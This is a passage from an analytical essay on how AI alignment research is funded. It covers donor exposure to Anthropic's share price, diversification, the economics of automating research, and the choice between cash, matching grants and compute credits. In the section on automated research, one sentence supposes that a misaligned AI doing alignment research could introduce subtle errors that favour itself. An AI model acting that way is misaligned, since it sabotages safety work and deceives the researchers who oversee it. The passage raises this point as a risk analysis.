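Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The promised giving in the first three rows of the table would be worth about $121 billion at the lower price and $201 billion at the higher one, a rise of $80 billion in eight days.

A 50 percent rise in Anthropic's share price could more than double the value of the Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for each 50 percent rise in the company's value, and that the first such rise would come at about $124.50 a share. The fund's existing shares were worth $70 billion at the listing price. At $124.50 they would be worth $105 billion, and the additional shares could bring the total to nearly $148 billion.

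TNW pointed out that a fall in AI valuations would shrink several donors' budgets at once, and existing funders are exposed too. Coefficient Giving's founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, though they moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) says Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of that came from other donors. Having more donors makes Coefficient Giving less dependent on one couple, but new donors who hold Anthropic shares do not protect it from a fall in AI valuations.

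Suppose a group has four donors, each with a 20 percent chance of stopping in a given year. The chance that all four stop is 0.16 percent if they decide for unrelated reasons, but 20 percent if they all stop whenever AI shares crash. Effective altruists have already seen a large donor's fortune disappear. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes the movement as still reckoning with the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency business. Having many donors would have limited that damage, but it helps much less when they own the same shares.

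Research would probably fall by less than its funding, because a crash would make chips and machine-learning researchers cheaper. If funding halved and costs fell by 20 percent, research would fall by 37.5 percent. Whether the field needed less research would depend on the cause of the crash. If AI progress had slowed, researchers would have more time. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists cheaper open-weight models among the threats to Anthropic's share price. Competition from such models could destroy much of Anthropic's value without making AI safer.

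Funders can reduce the risk by selling some shares once the restrictions end and buying other assets. Suppose a foundation spends 10 percent of its assets each year, and the price of Anthropic shares halves. Its grants would halve if it held only those shares, but would fall by a quarter if half of its money was in assets that kept their value.

The form of funding also affects how much income a group loses when its other donors give less. If those donors cut their gifts from $4 million to $2 million, an uncapped 1:1 match falls by the same amount, and the group's income drops from $8 million to $4 million. With a fixed grant of $4 million, its income drops only to $6 million. Compute credits may become easier to get in a crash, because cloud companies then have more idle chips.

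### Could automated research replace scarce researchers?

Resolution plans to automate part of its alignment research. If AI systems can do much of the work, a field that cannot hire more people could buy computing instead. How much more research this would buy depends on how long people need to check the systems' output.

In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, each costs $200,000 and works 2,000 hours a year. An experiment needs 100 hours of their time and $5,000 of computing. An AI system then does the work that took 80 of those hours, using another $4,000 of computing.

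| How the group works | Researchers' hours per experiment | Experiments a year | Computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without automation | 100 | 200 | $1 million |
| Automation, no extra checking | 20 | 1,000 | $9 million |
| Automation, 60 hours of extra checking | 80 | 250 | $2.25 million |

In the second row, computing takes up 82 percent of the group's budget, up from a third. If the group still had its original $3 million, it could run about 270 experiments with fewer than three researchers, so it would be limited by money for chips rather than by a lack of researchers. In the third row, people are still the main constraint, and automation raises output by only a quarter.

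Alignment research may be closer to the third row than other kinds of machine learning. A quick test can show whether a program runs faster, but a claim that a model is safe can be wrong in ways that no quick test reveals. If the system doing the research is misaligned, it may also make hard-to-spot errors that favour it. Experienced researchers would then become more valuable, because each could oversee far more work, while people who mainly run routine experiments would be less in demand.

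Money would still go further on chips than on hiring. Alignment groups buy such a small share of the world's chips that their purchases barely affect the price. But other buyers' demand can raise the price they pay, as it did when it pushed up chip rents in 2026.

### Cash, matches or credits?

Cash is usually more useful than credits to a single non-profit that wants to hire, but credits can be more useful to a field with a fixed number of researchers. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and a funder gives their employers another $2 million. If the money is cash, the groups may simply use it to hire one another's staff. If it is credits, each researcher gets $20,000 of computing. The groups can't turn that into pay rises unless the credits replace computing they were already going to buy. Credits could therefore produce more research even if every group would prefer cash.

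That advantage disappears when groups can recruit from outside. A mathematician moving into alignment needs a salary and a supervisor long before a large cluster, so credits would pay for the wrong thing. Cash also suits a shortage of mentors, because it can pay for assistants to take over their administrative work, or replace the income a university loses when a professor teaches less and supervises more.

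When evaluators are scarce, matching grants save their time by relying on other donors to choose projects, and tax credits save it by relying on companies to choose. A match saves little time if the other donors copy the big funder, and a tax credit saves little if the tax authority has to hire the same experts to check claims. When ideas are scarce, small grants that leave researchers free to change direction are a better fit, because a match would favour ideas that donors already like and compute credits would favour ideas that need a lot of computing.

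A per-person subsidy can pay for hires that add nobody to the field. If a funder pays $100,000 for each researcher a group adds, the group can collect the money by hiring from another alignment group. Paying only for people new to alignment research would fix this, and a funder can check a CV much more easily than it can check what a company would have spent without the subsidy.
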